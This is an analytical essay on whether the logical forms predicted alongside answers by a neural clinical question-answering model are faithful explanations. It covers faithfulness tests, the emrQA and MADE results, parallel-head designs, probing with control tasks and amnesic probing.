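# Predicted logical forms as explanations of neural question answering

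## What is a logical form, and what makes an explanation faithful?

Question answering systems take a question in ordinary language and return an answer. Most now run on neural networks, and it is hard to tell from a network's internal arithmetic why it gave one answer and not another. Some systems therefore also return a logical form, a structured expression, such as a database query, that states what the question asks for. *Entity-Enriched Neural Models for Clinical Question Answering* (Rawat, Weng and colleagues, 2020) presents such a system for hospital records and describes its logical forms as a rationale for its answers. Whether that description is right depends on what the network computed and on what one takes the logical form to explain.

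### One question, two ways of answering it

Suppose a doctor asks "What is her current dose of iron?" and the patient's note has two lines:

> Iron 325 mg p.o. t.i.d.
>
> Nitroglycerin 40 mg

("P.o." means by mouth and "t.i.d." three times a day.) The question and the iron line come from a collection of more than 400,000 questions and answers on medical records that Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues (2018) present in *emrQA*; the nitroglycerin line adapts another of their examples. In their notation the question has this logical form:

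`MedicationEvent (|medication|) [dosage=x]`

"MedicationEvent" is a type of event in a schema that medical experts created, |medication| is a slot for a drug name, and x is the value the answer must supply. With iron in the slot, the form means "find the record of this patient taking iron and return the dosage."

A physician assigned such forms to 680 question templates and needed only 94, so many wordings share a form. Rawat and colleagues list six for this one, including "What is the dosage of |medication|?" and "How much |medication| does the patient take per day?" The grouping is a little rough. The patient takes 325 mg three times a day, so the literal answer to the per-day question is 975 mg. The person who assigns a logical form has therefore already chosen how to simplify the question.

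Logical forms come from semantic parsing, the field that translates sentences into expressions a machine can run. *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding* (Liang, 2016) gives the question "What is the largest prime less than 10?" the form max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)). A program called the executor evaluates the form in a context, which defines the symbol "primes" as the set {2, 3, 5, 7, 11, …}. The executor intersects this set with the numbers below 10, which leaves {2, 3, 5, 7}, and returns the largest, 7. This result is the form's denotation, written y = ⟦z⟧<sub>c</sub>, where z is the logical form, c the context and y the denotation. In a database example from *Learning an Executable Neural Semantic Parser* (Cheng, Reddy and colleagues, 2017), "What is the longest river in Ohio?" becomes longest(and(type.river, location(Ohio))), and a database of US geography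 returns the Ohio River. According to *A Survey on Semantic Parsing* (2018), researchers use "logical form", "meaning representation" and "program" interchangeably, and most work assumes a deterministic executor, such as the interpreter for the database language SQL, which always gives the same result for the same form and data.

To run the iron form, an executor needs a table with columns for drug and dosage. Pampari and colleagues had something close to that, because experts had already marked up their notes with pairs such as medication=Nitroglycerin, dosage=40mg, and the dataset's answers come from those marks. A new note is only text, so the executor has no such table to use. A network can instead read the question and the note together, score the words as possible beginnings and ends of an answer, and copy out the stretch with the best score, in this case "325 mg". This process doesn't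 run a logical form, but the system can still print one next to the answer, and a reader who sees both will naturally suppose that one led to the other.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties of explanations that researchers had often conflated: faithfulness, which means accurately reflecting the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausibility, which means convincing people. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, if developers train a component to imitate human-written explanations, its output will probably be plausible but may not be faithful.

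From here on, a rationale is an output that a system or its makers offer as the reason for an answer, whether or not it is the real reason. *Rationalization* (2017), on software that justifies its actions as a person might, likewise allows that rationalizations "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process". In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue against widespread use of "rationale", partly because the word suggests a human intention that the model may not have.

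A logical form is correct if it captures what the doctor asked, which is separate from whether it is faithful. Suppose the doctor asks for the patient's dosage of iron, and a database engine runs the logical form for that dosage on a table of the patient's drugs and returns 325 mg. The form is both correct and faithful. If the system instead misparses the question as `MedicationEvent (iron) [enddate=x]`, runs that, and returns the date the patient stops taking iron, the form is incorrect but still faithful to the computation. Because it is faithful, the doctor can use it to see where the mistake happened.

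A network might instead learn to copy the first number followed by "mg" in any note. When it answers 325 mg and prints the logical form for the dosage, the answer and form are both correct, but the explanation is unfaithful. When asked about nitroglycerin, it still answers 325 mg, now beside a correct form for the dosage of nitroglycerin. In the remaining case, it prints the form for the end date beside "325 mg". That form is both wrong and unfaithful, but readers can see the mismatch. A correct but unfaithful form is more dangerous because it looks exactly like the output of the database engine. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached that prediction. They suggest that this may be the worst case.

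### How researchers have tested for faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the existing tests of faithfulness, but no agreed definition. They set out the assumptions so that others could debate them.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It follows that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to a different decision from the model's own. This test suits logical forms well, because experimenters can execute a logical form on the facts in the note and compare the result with the network's answer. For explanations that cannot be executed, they can ask people to predict the model's answer from the input and the explanation alone. A mismatch is strong evidence that the explanation is unfaithful, but a match is much weaker evidence that it is faithful, because models with different workings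 can agree. For example, the network that copies the first dose and the engine that looks up the drug give the same answer on every note that lists a single drug with a single dose. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation matches the model's internal mechanism step by step. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise the same difficulty about the simplified stand-in models that researchers use to trace a large model's workings, because a test on outputs cannot distinguish two mechanisms whose outputs never differ.

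The prediction assumption is that on similar inputs a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Suppose the network answers 325 mg to two of the six wordings of the dosage question, but its logical form contains dosage for one and end date for the other. By this assumption, the forms do not reflect the network's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that one such pair is enough to refute faithfulness, while a proof would have to cover a very large number of inputs.

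The linearity assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Heat maps, which shade the words of a text by their supposed importance, and erasure tests, which delete the important words and check that the decision changes, both rely on it. An erasure test can also be applied to a logical form. Deleting the iron line should change the answer, and deleting the nitroglycerin line should not. Independence is hard to believe here, since "325 mg" is the right answer only because "Iron" comes before it.

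Jacovi and Goldberg's firmest advice is not to use human approval to test whether an explanation is faithful. If people understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation matched it, they would not need the explanation. For much the same reason, nobody can write an answer key of the model's true reasons. If a system reproduces a physician's logical form for the iron question, it has produced a correct form, but how the network got "325 mg" is still unknown. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users do better at their task because they trust the nicer-looking explanations, even though none of the highlights reflect how the model reached its answer.

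Later experimental work supports them. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took the step-by-step reasoning that two models wrote for school mathematics problems, deleted earlier sentences one at a time, and had the model regenerate the next step to find which sentences affected it. Eighty people tried to pick the influential sentence out of four and succeeded 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. In one item, the influential sentence was the filler "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The figure does not transfer directly to logical forms, because predicting the effect of a deleted sentence is an unusual task and reasoning text is very different from a database query. But the result does show that a fluent text can reveal little to its readers about what influenced it. People can still catch some unfaithful explanations,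 such as a logical form for an end date when the answer is "325 mg", but they cannot tell by looking whether a form that fits the answer is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to yes-or-no verdicts. An explanation approximates the computation and so loses information, and anyone who looks for inputs where the two disagree can expect to find some. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or within a particular region of inputs. For example, logical forms might be a good guide to how a network handles dosage questions about a single drug, but a poor guide to how it handles questions that compare laboratory results over several years.

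They did not settle how to measure such degrees, and the problem is still open. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, trained models to do better on one measure of the faithfulness of their written reasoning, but the gains did not consistently carry over to other measures. A degree of faithfulness therefore depends on the test used, and two tests may give different results.

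### What a logical form might explain

Part of the disagreement comes from the explanations themselves. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that accuracy can be assessed only against a definite claim, and that many explanations do not make one. Highlighted words could mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words alone would be enough to produce it, and tests of these two readings can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their analysis covers highlights and importance scores, but the point applies at least as strongly to logical forms. The logical form for the dosage question, shown beside "325 mg", could be read as three different claims, and later sections examine which of them the evidence supports.

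The most modest claim is about how the model understood the question, for example that it identified the doctor's question as asking for the dosage of iron rather than an end date. Liang observes that one can understand the question about the largest prime below 10 without computing the answer. This separation lets engineers build the parser and the executor independently. It also means that even a perfectly faithful account of how the model understood a question may not explain how it produced the answer.

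A stronger claim is that the form explains how the model found the answer in the text. This is reasonable for a database, because the executor follows the form and fills in x. For a clinical note, the form leaves out most of the process, including how to recognise "325 mg" as a dosage and connect it with the word before it. If the patient took 325 mg in May and 150 mg in June, the form does not determine which value is right, because "What is the current dose?" and "What was the dosage prescribed?" have the same form. At best, the form specifies what to find, and some other process has to find it. That process may also find the right value for a bad reason, just as a logical form can misstate the question and return the right answer by coincidence.

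The remaining claim is about why the model produced this form and not another. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) shows how this can remain unexplained even when the explanation causes the answer. It concerns classifiers with two parts, a selector that picks out some words and a predictor that sees only those words. In its thought experiment, an unrestricted model reads a whole text and reaches a decision. A selector then passes on the first word if the decision is positive and the first two words if it is negative, and the predictor learns to infer the decision from the number of words it receives. The selected words therefore cause the output without explaining anything about how the decision was made.

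Jacovi and Goldberg looked for traces of this in real systems. They trained a separate network to predict the decisions of three such classifiers from the positions of the selected words alone. On a news-sorting task where random guessing scores 25%, the network scored between 35% and 42%. As they acknowledge, this does not prove that the classifiers used the positions as a code, but nothing in the design prevented it.

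Executing a logical form ensures that the answer follows from the form, but it does not show why the network predicted that form. Suppose the engine runs the logical form for the dosage of iron and returns 325 mg. The network may have written "dosage" because the doctor wrote "dose", or because nearly every question about iron in its training data was about dosage.

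## What did the clinical study that called logical forms rationales show?

Rawat and colleagues trained one network to copy an answer out of a clinical note and to predict the question's logical form, which they did not execute. Their main aim was to handle the many ways doctors ask the same question, because existing systems did badly on wordings that were missing from their training data. But they also presented the logical forms as explanations. In the abstract they write that the predicted forms "also serve as a rationale for the answer". In the introduction they describe the form as an explanation of "why the answer was predicted", and in the conclusion they expect it to make the answer more credible to physicians.

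The idea goes back to emrQA, the dataset the study used. Pampari and colleagues hoped emrQA would help researchers build models that "justify answers with corresponding logical forms", and suggested that a model might learn the logical form and the answer jointly. Preethi Raghavan worked on both the emrQA paper and the clinical study.

### The data

emrQA began with real questions. Pampari and colleagues polled physicians at the Veterans Administration, which runs hospitals for former members of the US military, and added questions that medical experts had written about 71 patient records. Replacing the drugs, diseases and tests in these questions with slots gave them the 680 templates, which they filled from the marked-up notes. Rawat and colleagues count 30 logical forms in emrQA, not 94, probably in part because the notes supplied answers for only 53% of the question types.

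Their other dataset, MADE, comes from a research competition on finding drugs and their adverse effects in patient notes. Rawat and colleagues turned it into questions and answers by the same procedure. The experts who annotated the notes marked little besides drugs and their effects, so MADE has only eight logical forms.

To test the network on new wordings, the researchers trained it on 70% of the templates for each logical form and held back the rest. Of the six wordings of the dosage question, four went into training and two into validation and testing. The test notes were also new, but the network never had to produce a form it had not seen in training.

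They also varied how much of the note the network received. In the sentence setting, it received only the sentence containing the answer. In the paragraph setting, it also received 15 to 20 surrounding sentences, with the answer at a random position so that the network could not learn to look in the middle. Both settings are easier than a doctor's real problem because the experimenters had already found the right part of the record.

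### The model

The network builds on BERT, a language model that turns each word of a text into a vector that depends on the words around it. Rawat and colleagues used clinicalBERT, a version with further training on hospital notes. They then added medical knowledge with MetaMap, a program that tags words with categories such as "diagnostic procedure" or "sign or symptom". The network combines the vector v for a word with the vector e for its tag:

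h = σ(W₁v + W₂e + b)

Here W₁, W₂ and b are learned numbers and σ is a nonlinear function. For a word without a tag, the network leaves out W₂e.

In one of their examples, the question is "How was diffuse infiltrative diagnosed?" and the note mentions a chest x-ray that showed a "diffuse infiltrative process". MetaMap mistakenly tags "infiltrative" as a therapeutic or preventive procedure, though the word describes a finding on the x-ray. But it makes the same mistake in the question and in the note, so the tag can still help the network connect the two.

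Two heads, or small output layers, read the combined vectors. The span head picks the words to copy. The logical-form head reads a single pooled vector, which summarises the question and the note together, and picks one of the 30 forms on emrQA or one of the 8 on MADE. For the question "Has the patient ever gone into edema?", the diagram by Rawat and colleagues shows this form:

`ConditionEvent(|problem|) OR SymptomEvent(|problem|)`

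The correct logical form still has an empty slot. It would be the same form if the doctor had asked about asthma, and the dosage questions about iron and nitroglycerin also share one form. A reader cannot tell from the form which drug the doctor meant until something else fills it in.

Training minimises a weighted sum of two penalties:

L = w·L<sub>lf</sub> + (1 − w)·L<sub>span</sub>

L<sub>lf</sub> is the penalty for choosing the wrong form, L<sub>span</sub> is the penalty for marking the wrong stretch of text, and w sets their relative importance. Rawat and colleagues used w = 0.3 for emrQA and 0.2 for MADE. Neither term compares the form with the answer, so if the network correctly marks "325 mg" but picks the form for an end date, it is penalized for the wrong form but not for the mismatch. The heads also don't receive each other's output, so nothing in the design forces them to agree.

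### Did predicting forms improve the answers?

Mostly it did. The table gives F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between the network's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. All columns except the last are for networks that had not seen the test wordings.

| Setting | BERT | clinicalBERT | With medical tags | With tags and form prediction | clinicalBERT trained on all wordings |
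|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| emrQA, sentence | 72.13 | 74.75 | 77.39 | 79.87 | 82.34 |
| emrQA, paragraph | 64.19 | 65.45 | 66.15 | 67.21 | 72.51 |
| MADE, sentence | 68.45 | 70.19 | 71.51 | 73.83 | 73.70 |
| MADE, paragraph | 63.39 | 64.97 | 65.71 | 64.58 | 66.89 |

On emrQA sentences, form prediction closed half the gap between the network with tags and a clinicalBERT trained on every wording, and on MADE sentences it closed the whole gap. These are good results for a method that needs no extra labels once a physician has assigned forms to templates.

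Rawat and colleagues credit form prediction with an improvement of about 5% over BERT on emrQA, but that figure also includes the effects of clinical training and medical tags. Form prediction alone had a smaller effect, raising scores by 1.1 to 2.5 points in three settings and lowering them by 1.1 points on MADE paragraphs. The researchers report one score for each model, without repeated training runs, so differences of about one point in either direction could be noise.

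They suggest that form prediction did not help on MADE paragraphs because eight forms give the questions too little variety. That can't be the whole reason, because F1 rose by 2.3 points in the sentence setting, which has the same eight forms. Perhaps the form, which indicates whether the answer is a dose, a date or a disease, helps the network choose what to copy from the right sentence but is less useful for finding that sentence in a paragraph. In another experiment, which counts somewhat against this guess, they trained the network to judge whether a sentence contains the evidence for an answer, and form prediction raised its F1 from 0.78 to 0.82.

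These gains reflect how useful the forms are as training material. Learning a related task can improve a network's internal vectors even if nobody looks at the extra output, so a doctor can't tell from better answers whether the form beside a particular answer explains it.

### How often was the form right?

Rawat and colleagues do ask directly whether the model provides "a supporting rationale". To find out, they compared the predicted forms with the physician's. They did this only in the sentence setting, where form prediction had helped the most. When they required the whole form to match, F1 was 0.59 on emrQA and 0.45 on MADE. (For forms, F1 combines precision, the share of the network's choices of a form that are right, with recall, the share of that form's questions on which the network chooses it.)

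They noticed that the network mostly confused forms with similar meanings, such as those for "What were the results of the abnormal BMI on 2094-12-02?" and "What were the abnormal results of BMI?", which are long and have much in common. They therefore added a relaxed score, which splits each form into tokens and gives credit for every token that matches. By this score, F1 rose to 0.92 on emrQA and 0.84 on MADE. They concluded that the model can efficiently identify the important information in a question.

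The relaxed score can hide serious mistakes. These are two of the eight MADE forms:

`MedicationEvent (|medication|) causes ConditionEvent (x) OR SymptomEvent (x)`

`MedicationEvent (|medication|) given ConditionEvent (x) OR SymptomEvent (x)`

The two logical forms each have five tokens: the medication event, the word "causes" or "given", the condition event, "OR" and the symptom event. Four of the five match, so if the network picks one form when the other is correct, its relaxed precision and recall are both 4/5 and it scores 0.80. But the form with "causes" is for questions about side effects, and the form with "given" is for questions about why the patient takes the drug.

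Suppose a note reads "Started prednisone for asthma, developed high blood sugar." A doctor asks why the patient is on prednisone, and the system answers "asthma" and prints the form with "causes". The answer is right, but a doctor who takes the form as the explanation would conclude that prednisone caused the asthma. A network that mixed up these two forms every time would still score 0.80 on such questions, not far below the 0.84 that Rawat and colleagues report for MADE as a whole.

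Exact matching has the opposite fault, because it penalizes harmless errors. Two other MADE forms both represent the question of which condition a treatment was for and differ mainly in that one lists procedures and medications separately. Confusing them would hardly mislead anyone, but it counts as a complete failure. The rate of misleading forms therefore lies between the two scores. A full table of which forms the network confused would narrow that range. Rawat and colleagues analysed such a table but printed only the pair of BMI questions.

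### Right answers beside wrong forms

They also did not report how often a right answer appeared beside a wrong form. Their separate scores do put a lower limit on it, given one assumption. On emrQA sentences, 71.86% of the answers matched the correct answer exactly. The recall for whole forms was 0.61. If that figure is also the share of questions with the right form, then 39% of questions had a wrong one. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so they must overlap:

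0.7186 + 0.39 − 1 = 0.1086

The network therefore gave exactly the right answer but the wrong form on at least 11% of the test questions, which is about 2,100 of the 19,401 questions, or 15% of those it answered correctly. This share of the test questions would be 28% if the two kinds of error were unrelated, and could be as high as 39% if every wrong form came with a right answer. For MADE sentences, with 67.53% of answers right and a recall of 0.52, the same calculation gives a minimum of 16%.

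The study calls its scores "macro-weighted", which could mean either of two averages. If the study weighted each logical form by its number of questions, recall equals accuracy, the share of questions with the right form, because the average adds up the correct choices and divides by the total number of questions. If it gave every form equal weight, a rare form counts as much as a common one, so recall can differ from accuracy and the limit of 11% doesn't follow.

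The 11% isn't a count of unfaithful explanations either. Some of the wrong forms will be nearly equivalent to the right ones, and others may accurately reflect a misreading that didn't affect the answer. In the sentence setting, for example, a network could misread a question about side effects as one about the reason for a prescription and still answer correctly if the sentence mentions only one condition. The form would then be incorrect but faithful to that misreading. The reported scores can't separate these cases from the ones where the form had nothing to do with the answer.

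### What a form leaves out of the answer

Even a perfect score for form prediction would not have shown that the forms explain the answers. The physician assigned a form to each template before anyone filled its slots from a patient's note, so the correct form depends only on the question. A network that never saw the note could in principle choose the right form every time. Pampari and colleagues had trained a network to produce forms from questions alone. It got 22% right when the test wordings were new and 43% when it had seen them in training, though its task was harder because it had to write out the whole form, including the names of drugs and tests. The form scores therefore show how well a network classifies questions. Rawat and colleagues check forms and answers against separate answer keys, and never compare a form with the answer predicted alongside it.

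In the paper's opening example, a doctor asks, "How was the patient's extensive liver metastases diagnosed?" The note describes an MRI scan that revealed tumours in the spine and a CT scan that revealed tumours in the liver, so the right answer is the CT scan. The logical form stands for any laboratory test, procedure or vital sign that revealed the problem. According to Rawat and colleagues, it provides the rationale that such an event "needs to be extracted". The form fairly describes what the doctor wants, but if the network had wrongly copied out the MRI scan, the correct form would have been the same and would have seemed to justify that answer equally well.

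Other clinical tasks require systems to say where an answer came from. *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses* uses ArchEHR-QA, a collection of patients' questions about their time in hospital, for which a system must write a 75-word answer and cite sentences from the clinical note. A citation may be unfaithful too, but a doctor can at least check whether the cited sentence supports the answer.

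There is also evidence that many emrQA questions don't demand much understanding. Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun (2020), in *Clinical Reading Comprehension*, sampled 50 questions from each of the dataset's two largest parts, on medications and on relations between events, and found the question's key phrase in 96% and 100% of the answers, respectively. Pampari and colleagues had taken the drug name for the question and the line for the answer from the same marked-up text, so a network can often find the line about iron by looking for the word "iron".

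Yue and colleagues also found that a network trained on 20% of the medication questions, or on 5% of the relation questions, did about as well as one trained on all of them. They rated a question as easy if it came from a template on which a simple network beat its own average, and 73% of the medication test questions and 91% of the relation test questions were easy by this measure. A harder test used 50 new questions that medical experts wrote about notes from a different source. The F1 of clinicalBERT fell from 93 on the original relation questions to 60 on the new ones, and to 49 on the 17 that were unlike anything in emrQA. These figures are rough because there were so few new questions, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

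Yue and colleagues did not study a network that predicts forms, so they did not show that Rawat and colleagues' network relied on matching words. They also counted the whole line as the answer, whereas Rawat and colleagues required the exact words within it. Matching "iron" finds the line but isn't enough to select "325 mg" rather than "t.i.d.", and here the distinction between dosage and end date could well matter. Still, any network in the paragraph setting could have used the shortcut, and the form would not reveal this because its slot for the drug is empty.

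Predicting logical forms usually helped the network with new wordings, and the forms give a readable guess at what the doctor was asking. Rawat and colleagues also call the forms rationales, but they provide no evidence that the form is why the network gave its answer.

### Later clinical systems

Later researchers mostly took up the study's work on differently worded questions. The review *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records*, which covers research up to September 2023, presents the study as one attempt to make systems handle paraphrased questions, a problem it describes as "still an ongoing issue". No later clinical study seems to have checked whether the logical forms correspond to the answers.

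Some newer systems get the answer by running the logical form. In *FHIRPath-QA*, Frew, Bheda and Tripp (2026) had language models write queries in FHIRPath, a language for searching health records in a standard format, and then ran the queries on real patient data. On questions in clinicians' wording, OpenAI's o4-mini failed 9% of the time with this method and 36% of the time when it answered from retrieved records instead.

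Pattnayak, Patel and colleagues (2025) also used the older design in *Clinical QA 2.0*. They trained clinicalBERT on emrQA with one head that copies out the answer and another that assigns it to one of five categories, such as medication or diagnosis. The second head raised the F1 of the answers from 79.5 to 81.7, a gain similar to the one from logical forms. Pattnayak and colleagues say that the categories make the system more interpretable, which is a weaker claim than calling them a rationale. The categories are also closer to the answers than logical forms are, because software derived the training labels from the words of the answer. But the category head does not use the copied answer, so the system can print "diagnosis" beside "Lisinopril 10mg daily". The network chose the right category for 90.7% of questions and gave exactly the right answer to 69.5%. From these figures, the share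 of all questions with a right answer but a wrong category could be anywhere from zero to 9.3%.

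## Can a network predict an answer and a logical form that do not depend on each other?

It can. In the network that Rawat and colleagues built, for example, neither head receives the other's output. Other systems connect answers and explanations differently. One way to compare them is to imagine an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of a computation with the rest held fixed, and ask whether replacing the explanation could change the answer.

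### Four designs

In this table, an arrow from A to B means that the system computes B from A.

| Design | What the system computes | Effect on the answer of replacing the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel heads | input → internal vectors; vectors → answer; vectors → explanation | None |
| Answer first | input → answer; input and answer → explanation | None |
| Explanation first, input still visible | input → explanation; input and explanation → answer | Depends on the model |
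| Explanation executed | input → explanation; explanation and database → answer | The answer changes whenever the new explanation has a different denotation |

Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, built a system that predicts an answer and then explains it. A classifier labels whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A text generator then writes an explanation, with the label as its first input. The explanation will tend to fit the label, but it can't affect which label the classifier picks. Camburu warns that such explanations may be unfaithful, since the generator has no access to the classifier's inner workings.

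A language model that writes its explanation first can still see the question and the note as it answers. If somebody changes "dosage" to "enddate" in the model's logical form, the model might follow the new form and return a date, or ignore it and copy "325 mg" from the note. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, call the first pattern a causal chain and the second a common cause, because in the second the instruction produces both the reasoning and the answer. A model can also rely on both routes or on neither. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, found that the pattern varies with the task and the model's training.

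Designers can try to stop a system from predicting the answer directly from the input by hiding the input from the part that predicts the answer. In another of Camburu's systems, a separate classifier received only the generated explanation and predicted the label from it, which lowered accuracy by about two points. Hiding the input is harder inside a single language model. The method in *CASE* (2026) stops the words of the answer from attending directly to the instruction, but the vectors for the reasoning can still carry information about the instruction.

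### Parallel heads

Three equations describe the parallel design:

h = enc(x)

answer = g(h)

form = f(h)

Here x is the question together with the note, enc is the shared encoder, h is its internal representation, g is the head that picks the answer, and f is the head that picks the logical form. Substituting the first equation into the second gives answer = g(enc(x)). This does not contain the logical form, so we know without an experiment that changing the form cannot change the answer. If someone replaces the form for the dosage with the form for the end date, the network still answers "325 mg". Deleting f after training would also leave every answer the same.

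The two heads can also rely on different information. In the clinical network they don't read the same vector, and even if they did, they could use different parts of it.

For example, imagine a toy network that handles only questions about a drug's dosage or its end date. As in the study's sentence setting, it receives the question and the one sentence that contains the answer. Its encoder outputs two numbers, h = (u, v):

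- u is 1 if the question has a word such as "dose" or "how much", and 0 otherwise.
- v is 1 if the sentence has a number followed by "mg", and 0 otherwise.

The form head reads only u and outputs the logical form for the dosage if u is 1 and the logical form for the end date if u is 0. The answer head reads only v and copies the number before "mg" if v is 1 and the date if v is 0.

Suppose the test has 50 dosage questions and 50 end-date questions. Every dosage question comes with a sentence that contains a dose, because the dose is the answer. Of the end-date questions, 48 come with a sentence that has a date and no dose, and two come with a sentence that has both, such as "Iron 325 mg, stop 12 May." The form head gets all 100 forms right. The answer head gets 98 answers right, but gives the dose instead of the date for the two sentences that have both. A doctor would see 98 correct answers,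 each beside a correct form, although the answer head never used the question.

### Influence during training

The forms do influence the answers in another way. Training adjusts the encoder's weights, θ, to reduce the combined penalty for wrong forms and wrong answers, so both penalties contribute to each adjustment:

∂L/∂θ = w · ∂L<sub>lf</sub>/∂θ + (1 − w) · ∂L<sub>span</sub>/∂θ

Rawat and colleagues describe this influence as an inductive bias, meaning that it makes the network more likely to learn some solutions than others. In the toy network, training on forms might be why the encoder computes u at all. An answer head that learned to use u as well as v could then get the last two questions right. A similar effect may explain why form prediction usually helped the clinical network with new wordings.

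However, the network's weights are fixed by the time a doctor asks a question. Training on logical forms may explain why the network's answers are better in general, but that explanation is the same for every question, regardless of which form the network outputs with the answer.

### Could both outputs come from one understanding of the question?

Someone can accept all of this and still defend the logical form as an explanation. A thermostat's display is normally a good guide to why the heating came on, because the display and the switch depend on the same sensor. This is true even though tampering with the display's digits wouldn't affect the heating. Similarly, the encoder may represent the doctor's question as a request for a dosage, and both heads may rely on that representation. The logical form would then accurately show how the network interpreted the question, although it did not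 cause the answer.

I think this is the best argument for the form. It would support only the most modest of the three claims, the one about how the model understood the question, but that could still be useful to a doctor. The equations don't rule the argument out, but they don't establish it either, because the toy network also has a shared encoder, and its display and switch are wired to different sensors. The argument holds only if the answer head uses the information expressed in the predicted form, and this has to be checked for each trained network.

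The form head's accuracy can't show whether the answer and the logical form depend on each other. The head works much like a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the vectors inside an already trained network. If the probe succeeds, the property can be decoded from the vectors, but the network may not use it. In the toy network, a probe given only v would predict the right form for 98 of the 100 questions, although v contains nothing about how the doctor worded them.

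In one respect, the form head provides weaker evidence than a probe. Researchers train a probe after the network has been trained, so the probe can't change what the network stores. The form head is trained together with the encoder, and the penalty for wrong forms pushes the encoder to store the form even if the answer head doesn't use it.

### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed because it has itself learned the task. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019). Because the labels are random, a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

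A probe with one hidden layer identified parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model, with 97.3% accuracy. It also got 92.8% on the control task, which uses random labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was only 4.5 points. A simpler linear probe got 97.2% on the real task but only 71.2% on the control. The linear probe's success is therefore better evidence that ELMo's vectors make parts of speech easy to read off.

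Measuring selectivity can also change which part of a network looks more informative. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier to identify the word, which is often enough to guess its part of speech.

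Two papers question this way of building controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same label in the control task, which makes the control unlike language and perhaps too easy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its method, which prompts the language model itself, scored 74% on random labels. That score made the method look unselective, but the study's other tests suggested that it was selective.

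Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the internal mechanisms of models, presents them as a baseline for probes. Newer versions can test for a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting a vector from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a vector's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls.

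An experimenter could apply the same idea to logical forms by shuffling them among questions whose sentences contain the same kinds of value. In the toy network, a probe given only v would do no better with the real forms than with the shuffled ones, because v is the same throughout each group. A probe given u would do better with the real forms. But the answer head ignores u, so even a perfect control would not show whether the network uses what the probe finds.

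### Removing the information

Researchers can test whether a network uses some information by removing it and seeing how the network's predictions change. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, the language model on which the clinical network builds. They trained a linear probe with weights W to predict a property from BERT's vectors. They then applied a projection P that removes the vectors' components along the directions the probe uses, so that WPh = 0 for every vector h. They repeated both steps on the resulting vectors until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they checked how well BERT could still predict words from the altered vectors.

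Removing anything from a vector may do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, which is high because it could see the word it had to predict. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
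|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

The probes found phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing that information did not harm word prediction at all. Removing part-of-speech information harmed it greatly, much more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much word prediction depended on that property. This is the clearest evidence here that a network can contain decodable information that its output does not need.

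The finding about phrases applies to BERT's last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, some of the middle layers mattered. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one.

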